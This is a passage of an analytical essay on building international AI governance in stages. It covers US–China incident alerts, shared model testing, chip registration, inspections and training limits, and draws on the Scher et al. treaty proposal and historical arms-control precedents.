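Governments would disagree most over the immediate measures, since a false alarm could cost a company billions. They could start with consequences that are easy to reverse, such as a duty to inform other governments and admit more testers. Even this would improve on the channel between Washington and Beijing, which so far has no list of events and no deadline.

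### Building up in stages

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would go much further than an advisory body. It would ban training above one compute threshold, require approval above a lower one and restrict some AI research. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run it. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, so they treat the treaty as an end goal and use an appendix to plan the stages from the present to full implementation.

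Some steps depend on earlier ones. Authorities have to find chips before they can monitor them, and monitor them before a limit on training can have much effect. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant functions inside the chips do not exist yet. Once those functions exist, fewer inspections would be necessary. The Council could admit other states later and change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect.

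A sequence that started from what Washington and Beijing had accepted by November 2026 might look like this.

| Stage | What the two governments would do | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Define which incidents to report and how soon | Channel agreed in principle, details missing |
| Tests | Run the same tests on their own models and exchange results | Bessent expects an exchange of methods |
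| Records | Register new chips and declare large sites | No sign of talks |
| Visits | Let the other side or a joint body check the declarations | Neither has offered |
| Limits | Stop or license the largest training runs | The United States rejects international regulation |

Starting with two countries simplifies the negotiation, but the arrangement would not last unless others joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but could not make others stop, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. They also warn that delay makes verification harder, because chips spread and more countries learn to make them.

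There is reason to take some steps, such as registering AI chips, earlier than their political difficulty would suggest. A government can agree in 2030 to a limit it rejected in 2027, but by then it may not be able to find chips that left the factory unregistered. Registration also restricts nobody's training, so governments that disagree about limits could still accept it. The obstacle is that China would have to declare chips that reached it in breach of American rules, and would want some assurance that the United States would not use the list to tighten its export controls.

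### Whether a weak body gets in the way

Accascina and others object to starting small because a weak body can use up the time and political will that a strong one would need. Governments can point to a panel or a dialogue when voters ask what they are doing about AI, and diplomats have time for only so many meetings. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) lists the United Nations' steps as an advisory body in 2023, the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and a scientific panel and first Global Dialogue in 2026. Over those three years, the process produced a report and a meeting, while the largest training runs grew perhaps a hundredfold.

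It is harder to show that a strong body would otherwise have existed. The United States opposes a global regulator, and its reasons have little to do with a shortage of diplomats. In 1946 governments tried to create a strong body for nuclear energy first, and there was no international control until the IAEA opened eleven years later.

Supporters of the gradual approach reply that no strong body has ever begun without facts that its members trusted. This is more convincing as a claim about measurement than as one about scientific agreement on the danger, which the Montreal Protocol showed was unnecessary. Ozone negotiators knew roughly how many tonnes of CFCs each producer made. In 1989, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical stockpiles and visit some of each other's sites. The two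 largest owners had therefore tried out verification on each other before joining the treaty, which had an inspectorate from the day it took effect.

Two weapons scandals of the early 1990s suggest that states can strengthen oversight more easily when a body already exists. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme and Russia's admission about Sverdlovsk each showed that a treaty had failed. The IAEA already had inspectors and a board, and states gave it wider powers within six years. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such organisation, and nine years after the admission its members still had no agreed inspection system. The lack of an agency explains only part of the difference, because biological weapons are also harder to inspect and the American government turned against the proposed inspection protocol.

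The body's work in the meantime probably matters more than how weak it is. A panel that only summarises published research would leave a later inspectorate to start almost from nothing. If its staff agreed on test methods, collected incident reports under common definitions and kept a register of chips, a later treaty could make the same work compulsory. The leaders' call and Guterres's request both mention testing and incident reports, but neither mentions a register of chips, which is the only one of these tasks that gets harder every year.
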